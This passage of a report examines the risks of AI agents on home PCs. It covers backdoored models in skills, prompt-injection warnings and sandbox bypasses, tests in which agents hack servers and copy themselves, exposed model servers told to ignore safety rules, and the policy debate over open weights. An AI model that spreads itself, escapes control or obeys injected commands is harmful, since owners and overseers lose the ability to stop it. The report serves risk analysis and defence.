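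*BadSkill*, a paper cited in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, also studies backdoored models hidden inside skills. There is little public evidence that anyone has harmed home users this way, but downloading models from the developer or an established uploader is still sensible. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the published one can reveal a damaged or replaced file, but not a backdoor that the uploader added before publishing the checksum.

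### What each protection stops

No single protection covers all these risks, so the owner needs several. The table shows what each one can do if it works properly.

| Protection | What it can stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account or PC | Damage to the owner's main files and theft of passwords stored there | The agent can misuse any online account that the owner connects |
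| Sandbox | Access to files and internet addresses that the owner hasn't approved | The agent can misuse the approved ones |
| Narrow permissions | Actions the agent doesn't need, such as deleting email | The agent can still give false or incomplete answers |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | Deletions, payments and messages that the owner recognises as wrong | The owner may approve requests without reading them |
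| Spending limit | Large losses from wrong or repeated purchases | The agent can still waste money up to the limit |

The missed contract deadline shows why the protection has to match the threat. A separate PC wouldn't have helped, because the mailbox is online. Read-only access to the mailbox would have kept the deadline email marked as unread, but the agent could still have left it out of the summary, so the owner would also have had to check the inbox.

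Microsoft recommends running OpenClaw in a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its files and programs separate from the rest of the PC. It also advises against connecting main personal or work accounts and recommends using login details with few privileges, according to *ASTELD*. An owner could follow this advice by giving the agent a separate email address and forwarding only selected messages to it, which would keep most private mail out of the agent's reach.

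A sandbox restricts what the agent's programs can reach. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced NemoClaw, a free package that combines OpenClaw with local models and OpenShell, a program meant to run agents more safely. The announcement included no test results, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenShell resists attacks. OpenClaw has its own sandbox, but Snyk published ways around it in February. A sandbox also can't protect private text that the harness has already sent to a hosted model, as *PlanTwin* (2026) points out. Running the model locally prevents that leak, so it complements a sandbox.

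Simple warnings in the prompt can help too. Nguyen and colleagues added instructions to ignore commands found in outside content, which reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Task completion fell by 16.9 points for one home-size model, Gemma 3 12B, but rose for two other models. Separate models that check text for attacks were much less effective, leaving attack success rates near 44%. None of these results measures how well the warnings would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

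There seem to be no reliable figures on which protections owners switch off. They may well switch off confirmation requests, which interrupt work they want the agent to do unattended. Adel el Hallak, an Nvidia executive, told Tom's Guide that he feels guilty if he doesn't give his home machine a job to do overnight. An agent that needs approval at 3 a.m. would stop until morning. The popularity of the skill that installs other skills also suggests that many owners value convenience over control, though download numbers don't show how they configured their agents. If an agent asked only before payments, deletions and outgoing messages, its owner would have fewer requests to approve and would be more likely to read them.

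## Could AI agents spread across home PCs?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into other computers and set up working copies of a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. If someone did this to thousands of home PCs, no company could switch off all the copies. But the test machines were weakly protected servers with datacenter graphics cards, not home PCs. A network of hijacked home PCs would also be less powerful than you would expect from its size.

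### What a spreading agent needs

To spread without help, an agent has to do five things:

1. **Obtain a model's weights.** This is easy with an open-weight model.
2. **Gain access to other machines.** This takes a security flaw, a stolen password or an owner who installs something harmful.
3. **Find enough graphics memory.** A 27B model with a long context needs 24 GB, which only 2% to 7% of gaming PCs have.
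4. **Keep running unnoticed** for long enough to make further copies.
5. **Pay for or steal what it needs.** A rented server costs money and may require an identity check. On a hijacked PC, the owner pays for the electricity.

The first and third steps would be much harder for a hosted frontier model, which would have to steal its own weights from the company hosting it and then find hardware that could run them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who considers this infeasible for now with a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos.

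An agent could also spread without copying model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers agents that copy only their own files and keep calling a hosted model. Such an agent needs hardly any graphics memory, but the company hosting the model can cut off every copy it identifies.

### What the tests found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, separately covers the steps an agent would take to spread. On 11 sets of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing a model on a new machine and keeping access to it.

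AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tasks were simplified, and some used simulated payment services and cloud providers. A model that fails them probably can't replicate, but AISI doesn't claim that passing them all means a model can.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a server and set up a working model there. The open-weight models copied themselves, while the hosted models installed Qwen3.5-122B because they couldn't copy their own weights.

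| Model | Type | Success, all runs | Success, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Home-size | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Home-size | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Home-size | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open, too large for a gaming card | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 15% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 72% | 81% |

The home-size models ran on a datacenter card with 80 GB of memory, so the test doesn't show how well a 4-bit copy on a gaming card would do. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also inexact, because GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model and used a different harness.

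In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented server to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A person gave it one prompt at the start and then didn't intervene. However, the prompt told the agent which machine to attack, and each target had a deliberate weakness and login details that the agent could find. None of the targets had security software. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly".

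In October, Anthropic published a study of cheaper hardware that used a simulated network of eight Android devices. The 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. No smaller open model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device rather than copying itself.

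The small models did better at single steps. Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware, including a PC with an RTX 4090. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the success rate for this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 at this work by the end of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The estimate assumes that a past trend will continue, but small models have often matched larger ones on short tests while falling far behind on long tasks. Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had started the programs, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't publicly shown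 a model spreading between real consumer devices.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a prototype that plans a new attack for each machine and runs open-weight models on the machines it takes over. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) covers what appears to be the same prototype and reports that its agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for a full attack. The agent had ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88% probably overstates how often it could copy itself without them.

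These results show what agents can do when someone tells them to spread. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no agent try to spread unprompted in its own evaluations, although other researchers have provoked some models into trying to copy themselves. For now, if an agent does spread, the more likely cause is that a person released it deliberately.

### From test servers to home PCs

A model spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. The average is roughly

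new copies = machines attacked × share with enough memory × success rate

Qwen3.6-27B had a 27% success rate, and 2% to 7% of gaming PCs have enough memory to run it. At those rates, a copy would have to attack between 53 and 185 gaming PCs, on average, to produce one new copy. This assumes home PCs are as easy to break into as the test servers, but most home PCs are behind a router that blocks unexpected incoming connections. Smaller models would fit on many more PCs, but they have done worse at completing the whole sequence.

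A person could avoid much of this difficulty by spreading the model with ordinary malware, since the agent would then need no hacking skill. Criminals already control a great many home devices. A botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf infected more than 2 million, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Many of these were cheap TV boxes, which are often much easier to take over than a PC.

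### Model servers that anyone can use

Strangers can use some owners' models without breaking in. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the PC it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers* describes a survey of these open servers by SentinelLABS (the research team of the security company SentinelOne) and Censys, which maps devices on the internet.

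Over 293 days, the survey found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). Far fewer were available at any one time. In the scans, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of all sightings. Between 32% and 56% were on telecom companies' networks, depending on how the researchers classified them, which means many were probably in people's homes.

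Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8B to 14B, found on 26% of the servers, and 1B to 7B was nearly as common. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which are much weaker than the best home-size models of late 2026.

A stranger who finds an open server can use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity. No company checks or logs the requests, and any record on the PC will probably go unnoticed. The stranger could, for example, generate scam emails that a hosted model might refuse to write.

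SentinelLABS describes such abuse as a possibility and reports no actual case. The closest sign is that at least 201 servers had standing instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The owners may have written these for their own use, so the instructions are weak evidence that criminals were using the servers.

SentinelLABS is most concerned about the 48% of servers whose models supported tool calls. But a tool call does nothing without a harness to run it, so the danger is greatest where the owner has also exposed an agent or connected the model to private documents.

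### What 10,000 hijacked PCs could produce

Suppose somebody hijacks 10,000 PCs with 24 GB graphics cards and runs one agent on each. An RTX 3090, which has 24 GB, generates about 38 tokens per second with a 4-bit 27B model, so the network would produce about 10,000 × 38 = 380,000 tokens per second. The table shows how the total varies with the hardware and the work.

| The 10,000 PCs | Model | Tokens per second, total |
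|---|---|---|
| All have an RTX 3090 and run one agent each | 27B | 380,000 |
| All have an RTX 5090 and run one agent each | 27B | 550,000 |
| All have an RTX 5060 Ti and handle many short requests at once | 8B | 4.1 million |
| A random selection of gaming PCs, counting only those with 24 GB or more | 27B | 7,600–27,000 |

The last row is the most realistic for malware that spreads indiscriminately, because only 200 to 700 of the 10,000 PCs would have enough memory for the 27B model. To get 10,000 PCs with enough memory, somebody would have to hijack 140,000 to 500,000 gaming PCs. The totals also assume that the PCs are always on. If the agents could work for only eight hours a day, the average output would fall by two-thirds.

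A rate of 380,000 tokens per second is enough to write about 100 million short emails a day. But according to NVIDIA, one 72-GPU datacenter rack could generate about three times as many tokens, 1.15 million per second, with a larger model.

A network of cheaper devices would produce much less. Anthropic split a 26B model across 15 TV boxes, which generated 0.39 tokens per second together. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic estimated a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but its combined computing power would equal at most 40 of NVIDIA's H100 datacenter chips. At 0.39 tokens per second each, those copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, as much as roughly 1,400 PCs with an RTX 3090.

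### Why they can't act as one large model

Home PCs can't combine into a datacenter because the connections between them are far too slow. A home connection might upload 50 megabits per second, while a link between AI servers can carry 400 gigabits per second, or 8,000 times as much. Messages also take longer to travel between two homes (30 milliseconds is assumed in the calculations below) than inside a datacenter, where they take a few millionths of a second.

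Kimi K2.6 takes up about 600 GB at 4 bits. If each 24 GB card held 20 GB of it, the model would need 30 PCs. One way to divide it is to give each PC a few consecutive layers. Every token then has to pass through all 30 PCs before the next one can start, which takes

30 × 0.03 seconds = 0.9 seconds

even if the calculations themselves take no time. An agent that wrote 111,000 tokens, the average for Qwen3.8-27B on the current Intelligence Index, would need about 28 hours. Drafting several tokens at a time might make this two or three times faster. The group could also work on several tasks at once, but each would still be slow.

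The other way is to divide every layer among all 30 PCs so that they calculate at the same time. They then have to combine their results about twice per layer. In a model with 60 layers, that means 120 exchanges and at least 3.6 seconds per token.

The group would also be fragile, because owners switch their PCs off. If each PC is available 95% of the time, all 30 are available at once only 0.95³⁰ = 21% of the time. Spare copies of each part would help, but would require more PCs.

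Training a model this way would be even harder. In the usual method, the machines repeatedly share updates about as large as the model. For a 27B model at 16 bits, each update is about 54 GB, which takes 2.4 hours to upload from home and about a second to send over the datacenter link. Developers can compress the updates or share them less often, but the difference is too large to remove entirely.

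The hijacked PCs would therefore work best as thousands of small, separate agents. They could send messages, search websites or try the same attack on many targets. They would be much less useful for a long project that none of them could manage alone. Repeated attempts can help if a program can check the results. At a 0.5% success rate, 10,000 attempts would give about 50 successes, though these might all be on the same few easy problems.

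### What would give a hijacked PC away

The owner of a gaming PC would probably notice slow games first. A 4-bit 27B model takes up at least 16.5 GiB of the graphics card's 24 GiB of memory, so a demanding game would stutter or fail to start. The fans would also run loudly while nobody was using the machine, and the room would get warmer.

If the agent added 300 watts to a PC's power draw around the clock, it would use 7.2 kWh a day and add about $40 a month to an American electricity bill. Across 10,000 PCs, the owners would pay a total of about $13,000 a day. Malware that ran only when the PC was idle would be harder to notice but would get less work done.

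Network traffic is a weaker sign of an agent spreading at home than at work. O'Reilly thinks sending 100 GB to each new machine would attract attention on a company network. But a compressed 27B model is about 18 GB, no larger than many game downloads, and the text an agent writes afterwards uses very little data. Attempts to find and attack other machines would look more suspicious, especially to an internet provider.

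Air and colleagues list other signs, such as unusual activity on the graphics card and a new model server running in the background. A PC whose owner runs a local agent would show both anyway, so an extra agent could go unnoticed for longer.

Such a network could be shut down even without a central off switch. *Anthropic предупреждает* cites the clean-up of Mirai, a 2016 botnet, as evidence that internet providers can remove most infections by isolating the affected connections. It puts the success rate at 92% within 14 days. An agent that could change its methods might be harder to remove, but it would still need a working connection to reach its next target.

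## What can be done about models that no host controls?

The best time to act is before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Rules on chips and computing power mostly miss home-size models, which take little computation to train by industry standards and far less to run. Once a dangerous ability has spread to home PCs, governments and companies can still make attacks less likely to succeed, but some defences take years to build.

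### Testing a model before release

A developer can test how much a model would help an attacker and keep the weights private if the risk is too high. For an open-weight model, the tests should include a retrained version, as OpenAI's tests of the larger gpt-oss model did.

Meta did less for Muse Glimmer. According to the model card, which appears in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta tested the model in chemistry and biology but only inferred its risk in hacking and loss of control. Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which Meta had rated a moderate risk or lower in both areas, so Meta gave it the same rating. The card mentions no test of a retrained version. Muse Spark was a hosted model, and if its rating depended on Meta's ability to block requests, it is weak evidence about a model on a home PC.

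Meta used six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory skills. The table shows four of them, with two other home-size models and the much larger Kimi K3 for comparison.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical problems in virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
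| Hazardous knowledge in biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous knowledge in chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |

Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones. A separate evaluation of the obstacles that stop real attackers also gave a rating of moderate or lower. But on laboratory procedures, Muse Glimmer came within 2 points of a model over 90 times its size. Comparing each new model with existing ones also allows risk to grow in small steps, as OpenAI's researchers warned about their own release.

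Meta's table also provides useful evidence about its competitors' models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests. The table includes Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B but not the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, and the scores on Alibaba's own model card don't show how much a retrained copy would help an attacker.

Meta said it assessed Muse Glimmer out of prudence, because its safety framework doesn't count the model as "Frontier AI". Anthropic wants the law to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A draft bill from US senators goes further and would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects that models would have to queue for approval and that China wouldn't impose the same rules on its own companies,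 according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Mandatory testing would affect home PCs only if "sufficiently capable" included small models. A law that copied Meta's definition would exempt Muse Glimmer. A stricter law would cover more home-size models, but thorough tests are expensive, and small developers would be less able to afford them than Meta or Google.

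### Delaying or withholding the weights

In a staged release, a developer first hosts the model, watches how people misuse it and publishes the weights later. Meta's larger models are a recent example. In August, Mark Zuckerberg promised to soon publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's latest foundation model, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta then released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, far too many for a gaming card, but it runs on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

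Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, though other people can remove such training cheaply. On the day of release, Meta published a model card with test results but said the full evaluation report would come later. Outside experts therefore couldn't examine the full report while Meta could still change its mind about releasing the weights. Publishing the report a month before the weights would have given them that chance and been little trouble for Meta.

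Withholding the weights entirely prevents outsiders from retraining the model, but it gives up the benefits of open release for privacy, competition and research. Withholding also does little if another developer publishes a similar model. The strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, as the Atlantic Council notes, so an American company acting alone would delay access only briefly.

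The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade to encourage releases that have passed safety checks. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Any company that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would help outsiders plan and might improve testing, but it would also put more capable models beyond anyone's control. Much would depend on whether the evaluators could stop a scheduled release.

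### Removing models from download sites

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face remove malware and some models made for illegal purposes. They generally allow models that people have modified to no longer refuse requests. These models have legitimate uses in security research and fiction, as well as harmful uses.

After a site removes a model, anyone who has downloaded it can upload it again. In early 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone was sharing the weights over BitTorrent, which lets users send files directly to each other. Meta asked websites to take down their copies, but the model continued to circulate. People can also share models offline, since a 4-bit 27B model fits on a cheap USB stick.

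The developer may not have the legal right to demand removal. Meta published Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and modify the model. Unsloth's page offers one such copy. Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence, but Meta published it on four download services, and all four would have to remove it.

Removing a file is still worthwhile when it could harm the person who downloads it, because a quick takedown protects everyone who hasn't downloaded it yet. Removal won't stop a determined attacker, who needs only one surviving copy.

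### Why hardware rules miss gaming cards

Several governments use the amount of computation in training as a sign that a model may be dangerous. Training a frontier model takes a large datacenter, which is hard to hide, and the developer can estimate the computation in advance:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a 27B model on 11 trillion tokens, about the usual amount for a recent open model of that size, takes 6 × 27 billion × 11 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A common legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about 56 times as many. The formula leaves out the training of a teacher model, so a distilled model can be more capable than the figure suggests.

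Running a model takes far less computation than training one. An RTX 5090 reached 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the reading test described earlier. At that rate, it would need about 16,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who watch datacenters for large training runs might notice a developer training a model, but they wouldn't notice someone running it at home.

US export rules cover some gaming cards, but only when a seller ships them to certain countries, including China. A chip's score under the rules is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A seller usually needs permission to ship a chip that scores 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 5,280. The score doesn't account for memory, which mostly determines how fast a home agent writes. The older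 RTX 3090 scores only about 2,300, although it has the same 24 GB of memory as the 4090 and runs the same 27B models.

Export controls can still limit who trains the most powerful models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers them "useless" for preventing someone from stacking eight graphics cards in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that they work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

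### Proposals that would reach consumer chips

One proposal is to make chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required this for exported chips above the performance limits, including the strongest gaming cards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress discussed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill that month. Nvidia has also started requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

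Location checks could help uncover chips smuggled to China, but they would not stop someone from running a harmful agent on a gaming card at home. To prevent that, the card or its software would have to detect harmful computations and block them.

Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast the RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 other people had written software that bypassed it on later cards as well. Recognising a forbidden language model would be harder than recognising one mining program, because a retrained or quantised copy has different weights and its calculations look much like those of any permitted model.

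Millions of cards already in use also lack such a feature. Owners could keep using them, or buy new ones from a manufacturer in a country without the rule. A Mac or a PC with enough system memory can run a model too, so the rule would have to cover most computers.

The privacy objection is just as serious. A chip that checked for forbidden tasks might have to read the owner's emails, documents and conversations with the agent. To be of much use to investigators, it might also have to report suspicious ones. Owners would then lose the privacy that is one of the main reasons to run an agent at home. Researchers are working on chip features that could enforce rules without revealing private data. Toner finds these features promising for verifying agreements between the United States and China but doubts that they would stop terrorists.

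The underlying difficulty is that the computation needed for any given ability keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck once the weights are public.

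### What the laws cover

Current laws on powerful AI models mostly regulate developers, and their thresholds are too high to cover a model small enough for a home PC. The table compares these thresholds with a 27B model trained on 11 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Threshold | Position of the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ training operations | About a sixth of the threshold |
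| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | About 1/56 of the threshold |
| China's draft export controls | Criteria include 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters and a top-10 ranking | About 1/56 of the operations and 1/74 of the parameters |

**The European Union's** AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so these rules could still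 cover a small but unusually dangerous model.

People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities have no duties as users under the Act, so an owner whose agent sorts family photographs is exempt. A small business owner whose agent checks invoices is not exempt, but users have few duties under the Act for a task like that.

Someone who retrains a model could in theory become responsible for it as a developer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the original computation. Retraining a 27B model on 10 million tokens uses about a millionth of the original computation, so the guidelines wouldn't apply to a hobbyist who removes its refusals this way.

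**California and New York** regulate companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. The main requirements, such as publishing a safety plan, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law regulates people who run a home-size model or retrain one. Laws against hacking and fraud apply to them, but the police first have to identify who was responsible.

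The Senate draft would override state AI laws. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override only the weaker ones and require more reports of safety incidents. Those reports would be useful evidence about hosted models, but they wouldn't cover models on home PCs, because developers have no records of what happens there.

**China** may restrict the supply of large open models. Its October 2026 draft, open for public comment until 15 November, would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list, according to Shivam (2026), *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the draft's size limit, while Alibaba's models for home PCs are far below it. But the draft also covers core technologies of models trained on "important" Chinese data, and officials could interpret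 that broadly. Access to certain hosted services would remain unrestricted.

The draft fits poorly with President Xi Jinping's call in July for countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, as described by the Atlantic Council. However, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) notes that the Chinese government was reportedly already considering limits on exports that month.

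In May 2025, the US Commerce Department began to withdraw a Biden administration rule that controlled exports of chips and model weights (*The Open Weight Paradox*). The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, so it wouldn't have affected home users. A new licensing system could face a challenge in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any such system regardless.

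### Preparing before an ability spreads

Toner argues that governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread and use the time before they do. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it is widely available:

time to prepare = warning before the first model has the ability + delay before widely available models have it

If experts foresee an ability 3 months before frontier models have it, and home-size models catch up 8 months later, defenders have 11 months to prepare. Better forecasts can lengthen the initial 3 months, and holding back weights can lengthen the 8 months that follow. Toner therefore supports limited delays, although she opposes trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

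Against hacking, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar services improve their security, and building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models. Against biological threats, her examples include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as illustrations, not expert recommendations. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI and against natural outbreaks, which makes the spending easier to justify.

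*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats such measures as a complement to limits on the models themselves, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. The two approaches work well together because the delay that limits provide is valuable only if somebody uses it to prepare.

The strategy works best when defenders can act quickly. A software company can often fix a known flaw within weeks, though many owners take much longer to install the update. Replacing old equipment in a hospital or power station can take years. Biology may be harder still. Anthropic worries that capable models could let attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defence would take several years even in the best case. If a defence takes 24 months and the buffer is 11 months, experts would need to foresee the danger 13 months earlier, or developers would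 have to hold back the weights for 13 months longer.

One of these buffers may already be running out. Toner cites OpenAI's statement about Deep Research, its hosted research agent from February 2025, that the company's models were close to meaningfully helping beginners create known biological threats. If the 10-to-22-month lag estimated earlier applies, home-size models would reach that level between December 2025 and December 2026. The lag is a weak guide to biology, but it is a good reason to test home-size models for this ability now.

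Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together or if someone finds a way to make models already on people's PCs much better at hacking. She also doesn't expect it to protect against AI systems that escape human control.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

The public argument is mostly about how cautious to be with the strongest open models. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful open weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Two days later, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions". More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*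 (2026).

OpenAI is among the signatories, so its position is less simple than the two camps suggest. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face also signed, as did OpenClaw, Nous Research, Ollama and LM Studio, whose software many home agents use. Anthropic did not sign, but it doesn't want a ban either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead supports tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, action against large-scale distillation of other companies' models, and mandatory safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

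Those who want more restrictions emphasise that publication cannot be undone. The letter's signatories accept this and admit that modified versions are hard to trace. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models on local hardware make it impossible to detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction or to enforce guardrails. That is too strong. Investigators can still watch for purchases of materials and other signs of an attack, although they lose the records a host would have.

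Opponents of restrictions fear that these would concentrate power in a few companies whose own models can fail or leak. They also expect Chinese developers to fill the gap. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once developers around the world are adapting open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and reduce American companies' incentive to innovate.

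Both sides have commercial interests. Developers of closed models benefit when governments make it harder to publish competing models, which critics such as Sacks call regulatory capture. Nvidia sells more chips when more people can run models themselves, and cloud companies such as Microsoft can rent out open models without paying to develop them.

The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. Amodei rejects the idea that open weights necessarily make AI safer. The answer probably differs by field. A defender can use a model to find and fix a software flaw before an attacker exploits it, but even if a model helps design a vaccine, testing, producing and distributing it is still slow.

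This affects how much evidence each side would demand before a release. Anthropic wants developers to answer such questions through rigorous tests before they publish a model. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the likely harm is small and reversible, such as more spam. It is a poor rule for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic, and by then the model would already be on people's PCs.
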